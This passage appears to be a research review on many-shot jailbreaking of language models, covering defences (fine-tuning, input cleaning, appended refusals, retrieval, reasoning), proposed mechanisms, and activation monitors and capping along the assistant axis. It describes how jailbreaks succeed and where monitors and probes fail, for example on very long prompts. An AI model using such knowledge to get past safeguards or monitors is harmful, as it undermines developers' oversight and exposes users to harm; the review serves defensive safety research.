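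Reinforcement learning gave the same result. For this experiment, the researchers replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations. They used a smaller model, identified as Claude Instant in the version of the paper Anthropic published in April 2024. Changing the floor, $K$, would have been the other way to provide lasting protection, but they saw no significant change in it.

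This result is discouraging because the test prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts and only three times as long. But 30 demonstrations is still a short prompt in this research, so the conclusion that such training fails at any length is an extrapolation. The researchers also leave open whether a different kind of training could work.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tested two changes to the prompt, using 256 harmful questions and between 8 and 205 harmful demonstrations. The first change added 20 examples of Claude 2.0 refusing harmful questions before everything else. The second added a warning at the start that the question might be a trick and that the model was free to refuse, and a short reminder at the end.

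With 205 demonstrations, the refusals reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 61% to 54%. The warnings reduced it to 2% and kept it low at every length tested. The researchers did not measure NLL in this experiment, so it is unknown whether the warnings changed the exponent or only the intercept.

The paper's main text says the questions were about deception, but its appendix says they came from all four categories of harm. The appendix is probably right, because in the study's main results the undefended rate with 205 demonstrations was 73% for deception but averaged 59% over the four categories, which is much closer to 61%.

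Twenty refusals are few compared with 205 harmful answers, and more might have worked better. But the researchers consider it impractical to adjust the number of refusals to the length of each prompt. The warnings look far more promising, although any loss of usefulness is unmeasured. A model warned about tricks might refuse more harmless questions or follow harmless demonstrations less closely.

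### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result from training Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations, a few number puzzles and many-shot prompts that ended in a good answer. The many-shot prompts contained 8 to 65 demonstrations of an assistant answering harmful questions or insulting the user.

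They also tested input cleaning, in which the company that runs the model removes the markers for user and assistant messages from the user's text. These markers may make a demonstrated pattern more noticeable to the model.

The table shows the share of acceptable answers, averaged over two AI judges. The prompts contained 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests:

| Test | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
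|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for insults. The judges also disagreed on the insults, with one accepting 27% of the answers and the other 46%. The researchers suspect that cleaning worked so well partly because a model this small has trouble recognising demonstrations without the usual markers. If so, cleaning may protect larger models less.

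Fine-tuning also changed the exponent. The slope on logarithmic axes, which is negative when demonstrations make harmful answers more likely, became slightly positive on three of the four tests. On the fourth, the first set of harmful requests, it was still negative, at −0.011, compared with −0.022 for cleaning alone. Extending this line, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would begin to appear at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the window in their experiments, but only about 3% of a million-token window. By the power-law test, fine-tuning stopped demonstrations from making harmful answers more likely on three tests, at least within the lengths they tried, and only delayed this effect on the fourth.

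The two studies measure NLL differently, but this should not explain why they disagree, because averaging over the tokens of an answer moves the whole line up or down and should hardly affect its slope. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their result to their training data, which included prompts without the standard markers. When they left these prompts out, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

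Prompt length could be another reason. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts about as long as the ones they tested, whereas Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as those in training. The flat slopes therefore do not show that protection extends to prompts much longer than those used in training, which the developer of a model with a very long window would need to know. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer prompts might solve any such problem, but they did not test this.

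They also tried training the model to predict the harmful demonstrations as well as the good answer at the end. This flattened the slopes very well, but they abandoned it because the model might have learned the bad behaviour.

### One refusal after the question

The refusals Anil and colleagues added may have had so little effect because they came at the start of the prompt. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead add one fixed refusal after the user's question. Their method, SafeEnd, requires no training and no access to the model's weights or activations.

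The idea came from an experiment on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of a harmful question and compared them with the activations for ordinary harmful and harmless requests. After one harmful demonstration, the question's activations were still similar to those for harmful requests, which the models refuse. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations, they moved progressively closer to those for harmless requests.

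The researchers interpret this drift as a temporary kind of fine-tuning. In their account, $N$ demonstrations change the activation $Z(x)$ of the final question $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_i$ is the training loss on demonstration $i$, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. Each demonstration moves the activation in the direction in which training on that demonstration would move it. A refusal should therefore move it back.

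The drift is a useful observation, but the derivation does not prove that the drift works like fine-tuning. It assumes that reading the demonstrations has the same effect as a training step, then calculates how that step would change the activations. The factor $1/N$ is also a problem because it turns the sum into an average. Sixteen similar demonstrations would then cause about the same shift as one, unless $\eta$ grew with $N$, yet the derivation was meant to explain why the drift increases.

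Attention heads draw only on the current position and earlier ones, so a refusal that comes after the question can affect the answer but cannot move the question's activations back. SafeEnd may work for a simpler reason, perhaps that the last example in the prompt is a refusal.

Whatever the reason, it worked well in the researchers' tests. They measured the rate of harmful answers with 32 to 256 harmful demonstrations, using an automatic classifier:

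| Model | Highest rate without defence | Highest rate with SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% (64 demonstrations) | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% (256) | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% (256) | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.1% (256) | 2.5% |

The rates with SafeEnd stayed low across this range, which is encouraging. However, the researchers did not measure NLL, so their results cannot show whether the exponent changed.

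The refusal worked much better at the end of the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Inserting ten refusals into the prompt gave a rate of 55.0%, and two methods of safety training gave 25.0% and 28.0%. The paper labels this comparison with other defences as using 32 demonstrations, but the undefended rates for Llama and Qwen match those it gives elsewhere for 64 and 256. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the gaps are too large for this to change the ranking.

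SafeEnd's measured side effects were small. It added about 0.05 seconds to a query with 64 demonstrations, and Llama's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. On two tests of harmless questions that a cautious model might refuse, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on one of them. One of the safety-training methods raised Llama's rates much more, to 28.0% and 17.0%.

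### Refusals that resemble the request

An example refusal may also help more if the request it answers resembles the user's. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. When a prompt arrives, a separate model finds the few stored requests most similar to it, and the system places these requests and their refusals before the user's text, along with an instruction to answer safely.

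The researchers tested retrieved refusals against 50 harmful demonstrations on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 45.4% to 7.4%, compared with 20.3% for a fixed set of refusals. With retrieved refusals, the rate fell from 34.5% to 0.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 32.8% to 14.0% on Qwen2.5 7B. The fixed refusals helped much more here than in Anil and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because there were 50 harmful demonstrations instead of 205. Without results at other lengths, it is unclear whether retrieved refusals would also become less effective as the prompt grew.

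Average scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but retrieval requires an extra model that needs 29 gigabytes of graphics memory, and it increased the time to run one benchmark from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds.

### Reasoning before answering

Some recent models may need less protection. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of Qwen3.5 9B, a model that reasons before it answers, and then asked it 240 new medical questions. None of its 194 answers was harmful, but it ran out of tokens while reasoning about the other 46 questions and never answered them. This never happened after 100 correct exchanges, so harmful demonstrations can apparently make a model less useful even when they do not make it harmful.

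This experiment doesn't show how much of the resistance comes from reasoning and how much from training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning by giving OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to think, without any training against attacks. In their many-shot tests, the models had to solve mathematics problems while the demonstrations encouraged a particular wrong answer, such as 42. The demonstrations generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

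These tests were easier than real use because the prompt told the models to ignore the passage containing the demonstrations, and each problem had one right answer. Results were mixed on more realistic harmful requests. The researchers partly blame ambiguous safety rules, which more reasoning cannot fully make up for. Even people often disagree about whether an answer gives general information or real help with a crime.

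### What happens to learning from harmless examples

A model that ignored all demonstrations would be immune to many-shot jailbreaking, but nobody could teach it a task by example. Anil and colleagues found that after supervised training on many-shot prompts, harmless demonstrations no longer made harmless answers more likely, and the exponent fell towards zero. They explain that the model had already learned to give such answers during training, so the demonstrations had nothing to add. The result therefore does not necessarily show that the model had lost the ability to learn from demonstrations. To test that, researchers need a task that the model can learn only from its prompt.

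Ackerman and Panickssery used such a task. They gave their model 1 to 64 examples with no instructions. Each example was a row of 16 ones and zeros followed by the matching row of the words "odd" and "even". The fine-tuned model performed essentially as well as the original. This is the most direct evidence that a defence can block harmful demonstrations and leave harmless ones effective. However, the test covered only one task, and the training data included other number puzzles to preserve this ability. Fine-tuning might have done more damage to the model's ability to learn a writing style or a set of categories from examples.

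The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on a conversation test fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. But in long harmless conversations, AI judges preferred the original model's answers 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18–23% of the time. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. The researchers think more varied training conversations would fix this.

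None of the three studies of warnings, SafeEnd and retrieved refusals tested whether a model can still learn a new task from many harmless demonstrations. Their benchmarks, where they used any, mostly test whether a model keeps its existing abilities, such as solving mathematics problems or answering questions about long documents. SafeEnd could plausibly cause more trouble with demonstrations than with single questions, because the refusal interrupts the user's pattern just before the model has to continue it.

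A direct test would give the same defended model hundreds of harmful demonstrations in some prompts and hundreds of harmless ones in others, and compare the exponents. Ackerman and Panickssery's study comes closest of these, with up to 48 harmful demonstrations and 64 harmless ones.

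## Do task vectors explain many-shot changes in behaviour?

Developers can defend a model without knowing how harmful demonstrations change its behaviour, but the mechanism might tell them which models are vulnerable and what a defence could break. The research on function vectors suggests an explanation of why larger models might be easier to mislead:

1. Larger models rely more on FV heads to learn from demonstrations.
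2. Harmful demonstrations work through the same heads as harmless ones.
3. Therefore larger models, with their stronger FV mechanism, are easier to shift with harmful demonstrations.

Only the claim about reliance has direct evidence. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling FV heads hurt larger models more than disabling induction heads did. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters with ten harmless demonstrations. But a model can rely more on a mechanism without that mechanism being stronger, and the study found no clear trend with model size in how much a single FV head can do. The word "stronger" in the conclusion therefore goes beyond the evidence.

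The argument also does not account for refusal, so it would be incomplete even if both premises were true. If post-training makes a larger model more resistant to the same extent that size makes it a better learner, harmful demonstrations may affect it no more than they affect a small one. The evidence that harmful demonstrations use the same heads is also indirect.

### What similar curves can show

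The main evidence for shared heads is that the NLL of the demonstrated answers follows a power law for both harmful and harmless demonstrations. Anil and colleagues also point out that the exponents for four categories of dangerous request were similar, although their content was very different. We would expect this if a single general process were responsible.

However, a curve only describes how much a model's output changes, and different components can produce the same change. Suppose one group of heads averages information from demonstrations about colours, and a separate group averages information from harmful answers. If both groups average in the same way, the two curves will have the same shape and even the same exponent, but disabling the first group would leave the effect of the harmful demonstrations intact. Researchers can tell this case from a shared circuit only by intervening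 on the heads.

A power law can even appear in an average when no single question follows one. Suppose that the NLL for each question falls exponentially, in proportion to $e^{-rn}$, and that the rate $r$ varies between questions. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities, with shape $\alpha$ and rate parameter $n_c$, the average is

$$\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

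This is the modified power law from Anil and colleagues' appendix, without the constants for height and floor. Their curves are averages over many questions, so the shape may partly reflect how much the questions differ. Arora and colleagues also found that four different formulas fitted post-trained models about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular circuit.

Research on harmless tasks gives some reason to doubt that all demonstrations use the same heads. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose output describes the task when translated into words. On the opposites task, for example, such a head might produce "opposite" or "reverse". In Llama 3.1 8B, similar tasks shared many of these heads, but unrelated tasks often used different ones. More demonstrations activated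 more of the heads and made their output stronger. On 14 of 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy. This is a plausible mechanism for many-shot learning, but these heads differ from FV heads, and the study did not test harmful demonstrations.

Dai and Patel found that, in all four models, compliance depended on the share of demonstrations that answered harmful requests, even when the total number of demonstrations was fixed. This rules out the simplest version of a shared task, in which demonstrations teach a model only to comply with the user, because helpful answers to ordinary requests would then teach compliance just as effectively as answers to harmful ones. The models might still form a vector for a narrower task, such as answering harmful requests.

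### Two models of a single attention head

Anil and colleagues' theory of the power law shows how a task vector could produce the change. In the version of their paper that Anthropic published in April 2024, they imagine a single attention head that passes everything the model learns from the demonstrations on to the final question. The main text refers to induction heads, but the appendix describes the set-up as a simplification of research on task vectors and function vectors.

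The head gives every demonstration the same attention score and gives a separate score to the marker at the start of the text. After $n$ demonstrations, its output is

$$h_n = \frac{c}{n+c}\,u_0 + \frac{n}{n+c}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\right)$$

where $u_0$ is what the head collects from the marker, $u_i$ is what it collects from demonstration $i$, and $c$ is the marker's attention weight relative to that of one demonstration. If $c = 4$, the demonstrations receive 20% of the attention when there is one of them, 50% when there are 4, 80% when there are 16 and 98% when there are 256.

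As $n$ grows, the output approaches a limit. Close to that limit, a small gap in the head's output causes a proportional gap in the probability of the harmful answer, so the exponent depends on how fast the gap in the output closes. Anil and colleagues consider two cases:

- **Exact repetition.** Every demonstration contributes the same vector $u$, as it might when an induction head reads a repeated token. The gap is $\frac{c}{n+c}(u_0 - u)$, which shrinks as $1/n$ in long prompts. The exponent is 1.
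- **Varied demonstrations.** "Banana: yellow" and "blood: red" both show that the task is to name a colour, but "blood: red" also slightly supports the task "say red". Such differences cancel out gradually, and their average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The exponent is 1/2, so halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations.

The exponent of 1/2 applies to a single prompt, where the leftover differences can push the probability up or down. In an average over many random prompts, most of these effects cancel and the remaining gap shrinks as $1/n$, which is why the earlier calculation for average probabilities gives an exponent of 1 in both cases. The published curves are averages, so 1 is the more relevant prediction.

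Anil and colleagues left testing the two mechanisms to future work. Neither case includes refusal. The approximation is also most reliable when the model has nearly reached its limit, while developers care most about when it starts to comply.

Later work supports parts of the theory on harmless tasks. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) derives almost the same formula, with $c = 1$, for a simplified form of attention. The demonstrations have a weight of $K/(K+1)$ and the question alone has a weight of $1/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues showed that a function vector is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from single demonstrations. With up to ten unambiguous demonstrations, FV heads spread their attention almost evenly, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. When some demonstrations were ambiguous, the heads concentrated on the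 clear ones, which the theory does not allow for.

The evidence is mixed on whether the marker's share of the attention shrinks as the prompt gets longer, as it does in the theory. Gao and Gao found that each reader head's attention to the start of the text was constant, which helps explain why their formula failed on longer prompts. Xiong and colleagues, who studied different tasks, found that the attention to everything except the demonstrations approached zero. Whether the marker's share shrinks may therefore depend on the head.

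### What the rival accounts predict

There are at least three other accounts of how demonstrations change behaviour. They overlap, but each makes a prediction that does not follow from the others:

| Account | What the demonstrations do | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Cause a few heads to write a representation of the task | Disabling FV heads found on harmless tasks also weakens harmful demonstrations |
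| Change of persona | Provide evidence about who is speaking | Behaviour changes on topics that the prompt never mentions, in ways that fit a character |
| Temporary weight update | Change the activations as training on the same examples would | Demonstrations and fine-tuning on the same examples cause matching changes |
| Continuation against refusal | Strengthen components that continue the pattern against those that refuse | Strengthening refusal blocks harmful answers but leaves the model able to copy other features of the demonstrations |

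More than one explanation could be true at once. For example, a task vector could carry information about a persona while separate refusal heads counteract its effect.

### A change in who is speaking

Bigelow and colleagues explain many-shot changes as a shift in the model's belief about which persona should answer. This account can explain the experiments with harmless facts about Hitler. None of those demonstrations contained a harmful answer, so it is hard to see how they could have produced a task vector for giving one. But a model that infers from the facts that the persona is Hitler can answer new questions as him.

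Research on fine-tuning shows that models have internal features that could support such a change. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models whose behaviour became broadly harmful after training on a narrow task. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into more interpretable features, and found that the training had amplified features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return the harmful models almost to normal. This is good evidence that persona features can cause harmful behaviour, but the study changed the models' weights, so it does not show that harmful demonstrations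 activate the same features.

The persona account could also explain why ordinary demonstrations made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B comply with fewer harmful requests. Dai and Patel suggest that these demonstrations strengthen the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. However, reordering 32 harmful and 32 ordinary demonstrations changed compliance by about 13 percentage points in OLMo 3.1 32B, 19 in Llama and 35 in Gemma. This would not happen if the models simply added up evidence about the speaker, because the total would be the same in any order.

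### Steering vectors made from several demonstrations

One of Bigelow and colleagues' own results fits poorly with the persona account. They normally make a steering vector from single questions with yes/no answers. In an exploratory experiment on psychopathy with Llama 3.1 8B, they put up to 128 demonstrations before the question and computed the vector the same way.

When the researchers scaled all the vectors to the same length, those computed with demonstrations had a weaker effect than the one from single questions, although more evidence of the trait might be expected to give a better vector. Their effect became slightly stronger with more demonstrations. The researchers could not explain this.

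The result contrasts with research showing that task vectors generally improve with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues found this in Gemma 3 models, and *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports it for small models trained on regression problems. In the small models, a vector from one demonstration did no better than chance, and performance improved steadily up to 50 demonstrations.

The scaling may explain part of the contrast. Before scaling, the vectors became much longer after the first demonstration and then grew slowly in most layers. As an invented example, suppose the single-question vector is $(3, 0)$ and the vector from many demonstrations is $(4, 3)$, where the first number measures the trait and the second measures something else, such as information about the format. Scaling the second vector from its length of 5 to a length of 3 gives $(2.4, 1.8)$. Its trait component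 falls from 4 to 2.4, which is below the single-question vector's 3. The experiment therefore shows that the vectors from several demonstrations point in a less effective direction, but not that they contain less information about the trait.

The experiment also tests task vectors only indirectly, because its steering vectors come from the last token of a text that already includes the answer. Li and colleagues found usable task vectors almost only at the token just before the answer. Dong and colleagues propose that an inserted vector acts like a single demonstration. This could explain why a vector from 128 demonstrations has less effect than the demonstrations themselves, but not why it is weaker than a vector from single questions.

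Still, the vector's similarity to the single-question vector dropped suddenly after the first demonstration, which counts against the simple idea that demonstrations and steering move the activations in the same direction. If they did, adding demonstrations should change the vector's length but not its direction. But this result covers only one trait in one model, and the Bayesian formula fitted the results of the main experiments, which used single-question vectors, well.

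### A temporary weight update

The idea that demonstrations act like training comes from simplified models that predict numbers. Suppose that a model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. A layer of linear attention can compute the same sum directly from the prompt. It gives the answer that a trained model would give, without changing any weights. Dong and colleagues describe how further layers can act as further steps.

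In this formula, each demonstration counts in proportion to $x_i^\top x$, the similarity between its input and the new one. Wang and colleagues point out that FV heads in real language models behave differently, because in most of the ambiguous tasks their preference for clear demonstrations depended more on the other demonstrations than on the new input. FV heads therefore do not seem to carry out this simple kind of training step, though other heads might.

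The equivalence between in-context learning and fine-tuning also weakens as a prompt gets longer. *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (2024) shows that with linear attention, demonstrations add to the result without reducing the question's contribution. In standard attention the weights must sum to 1, so more demonstrations leave less attention for the question. Adding demonstrations can then even make performance worse. It is also no longer formally the same as fine-tuning, and this difference should matter most in many-shot prompts.

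The persona experiments provide some behavioural evidence that in-context learning does not closely match training. Fine-tuning on archaic bird names can change a model's persona, but up to 90 demonstrations with the same content left it essentially unchanged. Far more demonstrations might have had an effect, so in-context learning could still loosely resemble training. A better test would compare how a model's activations change after it reads a set of harmful demonstrations with how they change after a small amount of training on the same set.

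### Continuation against refusal

Demonstrations might also work by making the model's tendency to continue a pattern stronger than its tendency to refuse. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied this competition in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using a jailbreak that exploits models' tendency to continue text. They disabled influential attention heads one at a time. If the model then gave harmful answers more often, they called the head a safety head, and if less often, a continuation head.

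They next strengthened these heads in Llama 2. On one set of harmful requests, the jailbreak normally succeeded 58% of the time. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 16%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%. The heads clearly influence harmful answers, but the researchers named them for that influence, so the names are little help in understanding how the heads work. The researchers did not test many-shot prompts or check whether the continuation heads are FV heads.

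Gautam and colleagues likewise reduced harmful compliance by completely disabling selected heads, and this mostly preserved behaviour on harmless requests. But halving or doubling the output of such heads had weak and inconsistent effects. This makes it less likely that every jailbreak depends on a simple balance between two groups of heads. Their experiment did not use many-shot prompts either.

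Dai and Patel provide behavioural evidence from prompts with 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful. They started every demonstrated answer with the same words and checked whether the model copied them. Llama 3.1 8B copied a neutral "Answer:" in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had evidently learned from the demonstrations but still refused, as the competition account predicts. Gemma 4 31B almost never copied the neutral opening when it refused. When the demonstrated opening instead signalled willingness to help, Gemma used it in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals, though that opening would fit badly with a refusal anyway. Gemma's refusals seem to override the whole answer, including the format, so the competition may work differently in different models.

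### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that disables FV heads while a model processes many harmful or persona demonstrations, or that extracts a task vector from such demonstrations and inserts it into a prompt without them. Bigelow and colleagues added steering vectors to prompts with up to 128 persona demonstrations, but they made those vectors by contrasting answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether FV heads are responsible for the change in behaviour.

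The closest experiment on attention heads is in *Overthinking the Truth*, where Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models demonstrations with correct or incorrect answers and examined the predictions at each layer. The two kinds of demonstration had similar effects in early layers, but after a certain layer the incorrect ones increasingly reduced accuracy. Some heads in late layers attended to the false answers and copied them, and disabling these "false induction heads" reduced the loss of accuracy. Researchers can therefore trace part of the effect of incorrect demonstrations to particular heads. But these heads copy information from the prompt, whereas the argument about model size concerns FV heads. The experiment also tested wrong answers rather than answers that the models had been trained to refuse to give.

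A direct test could start with yes/no personality questions, because their one-word answers resemble the tasks on which researchers found function vectors. Researchers could identify FV heads on harmless tasks, then disable them in prompts with 0 to 128 persona demonstrations. For comparison, they could disable induction heads with low FV scores, and random heads from the same layers. The test needs prompts without demonstrations because disabling a head might change the model's default answers rather than its learning from examples.

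If disabling FV heads greatly reduced the exponent for both persona and harmless demonstrations, while disabling the other heads did not, this would be strong evidence that both kinds of demonstration share a mechanism. If disabling FV heads reduced only the harmless exponent, persona demonstrations would have to work mainly through other components, and a defence might be able to target those without harming ordinary in-context learning. Testing the argument about model size would require repeating the experiment on models of several sizes from one family, with the same post-training, and then on requests that the models normally refuse.

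## Can a model's internal activations be used to detect or reverse the change?

Researchers can measure a change in behaviour without knowing which attention heads cause it. If a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, they can measure, before the model answers, how far the activations have moved along that direction, and they can push the activations back. Both methods have worked to some extent in open models. But a fixed push only delays the effect of harmful demonstrations, and changing the activations can also affect legitimate uses of the model.

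### Turning a trait into an alarm

A direction that represents a character trait is called a persona vector, after the paper *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), that paper used these vectors to monitor and steer traits like sycophancy, and to detect changes caused by fine-tuning.

Like the steering vectors that Bigelow and colleagues used, a persona vector is the difference between two averages. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, obtains the two sets of answers by instructing a model to show the trait or not to show it:

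$$v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-$$

Here $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ are the average activations at a given layer for answers with and without the trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, then compare a new prompt with this vector. They take the activation $a$ at the last token of the prompt and compute its projection:

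$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

The score is available before the model starts writing, so a developer can raise an alarm or block the answer whenever the score passes a threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers in two dimensions, that answers with the trait average $(4, 3)$ and answers without it average $(1, -1)$. The persona vector is $(3, 4)$, and $\|v\|^2 = 25$. The developer sets the threshold at 0.6:

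| Prompt | Activation | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | (1, 0.5) | 0.20 | No |
| 16 demonstrations of the trait | (2, 1) | 0.40 | No |
| 64 demonstrations of the trait | (3, 3) | 0.84 | Yes |
| Demonstrations of something else | (6, −3) | 0.24 | No |

The last prompt moves the activation almost twice as far as the 64 demonstrations do, but in a direction nearly perpendicular to the persona vector, so the score hardly changes. This kind of alarm detects only traits for which someone has built a vector.

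### How reliable are the readings?

Karny and colleagues tested scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in Llama 3.1 8B. They used system prompts that asked for each trait at a level from 1 to 10. For every trait, the requested level explained at least 90% of the variance in the scores.

This is a good result for such a simple method, but it compares the score with the behaviour requested in the prompt, not with the model's actual behaviour. The prompts also ranged from one extreme to the other, which makes a high correlation easier to get. If ten prompts with instructions to be toxic all scored about 0.9 and ten ordinary prompts all scored about 0.1, the overall correlation with behaviour could be nearly perfect without the score predicting which of the ordinary prompts would get a rude answer. A monitor for many-shot prompts has to make finer distinctions, for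 example between 10 harmful demonstrations and 40, so it needs testing within that one type of prompt.

Some monitors look for harmful requests instead of a changed model. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 38 ways of reading activations in 15 open models. Readings taken just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. But these readings largely tracked whether the model would refuse, and part of the gain came from refusals that the automatic count had missed because of their wording. If demonstrations make a model comply with harmful requests, they will probably lower such readings too.

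Readings taken earlier, at the end of the user's request, depended much less on the model's decision, but they were also worse at detecting harm. In every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked prompts better than the original version of Latent Guard, an existing monitor that reads activations at this point.

A persona monitor is meant to track the model's state, but it is less clear how much warning it gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a monitor for fine-tuning that distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly, but it detected the drift at about the same point as tests of the model's answers. When a prompt causes the drift, even a moment's warning is useful, because the developer can still stop the answer.

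Long prompts make monitoring harder. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers) on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99% of harmful requests in very long prompts, since a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. A probe that averaged over short windows and took the highest result missed only 3%, although its training data contained no long prompts. But one probe that relied on the highest values flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Averaging should dilute the signal less in a many-shot prompt where most of the text is harmful, but a threshold chosen on short prompts may still fail on long ones.

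### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues measure how far a model has moved from its normal character, whatever replaces it, so they don't need a separate vector for each trait. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average for the roles it fully adopted. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual Assistant persona.

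The researchers tracked this projection over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them steadily away from it. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variance in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous answer. This drift may therefore differ from the many-shot effect, in which earlier demonstrations change the answer to an identical final question.

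To find out whether drift predicts harm, Lu and colleagues began 2,750 conversations with different roles and questions, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The projection during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained about 15–27% of the variance. Projections near the Assistant end very rarely preceded harmful answers. A projection far from that end shows only that the model is playing another character, and much of the remaining variance depends on which character it is. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

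### Capping the activations

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor under the projection:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the assistant axis scaled to a length of 1, and $\tau$ is the floor. Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 3$. An activation of $(3, 2)$ has a projection of 3.4, which is above the floor, so it stays as it is. An activation of $(2, 0.5)$ has a projection of 1.6, so the method adds $1.4v$, which gives $(2.84, 1.62)$ and a projection of 3. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis does not change.

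The researchers tried various floors and ranges of layers. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In its summary of the work, Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50%.

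The reduction is large and has little measured downside, but it is relative. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Cutting those rates by 60% would leave 26–35%, far above the 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. The researchers also chose the settings based on their results on these same tests, so the result would probably be slightly worse on new ones.

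Capping may also affect normal behaviour. Anthropic says that capping intervenes only when activations drift beyond a normal range. But the paper sets the floor at about the average projection of ordinary Assistant answers, so presumably many ordinary answers fall a little below it and capping slightly raises their projections.

The problem is clearer in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) built a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3 32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's normal state was below the English floor, so the cap would alter its behaviour even when nothing was wrong, with the largest effect in languages with little text on the web.

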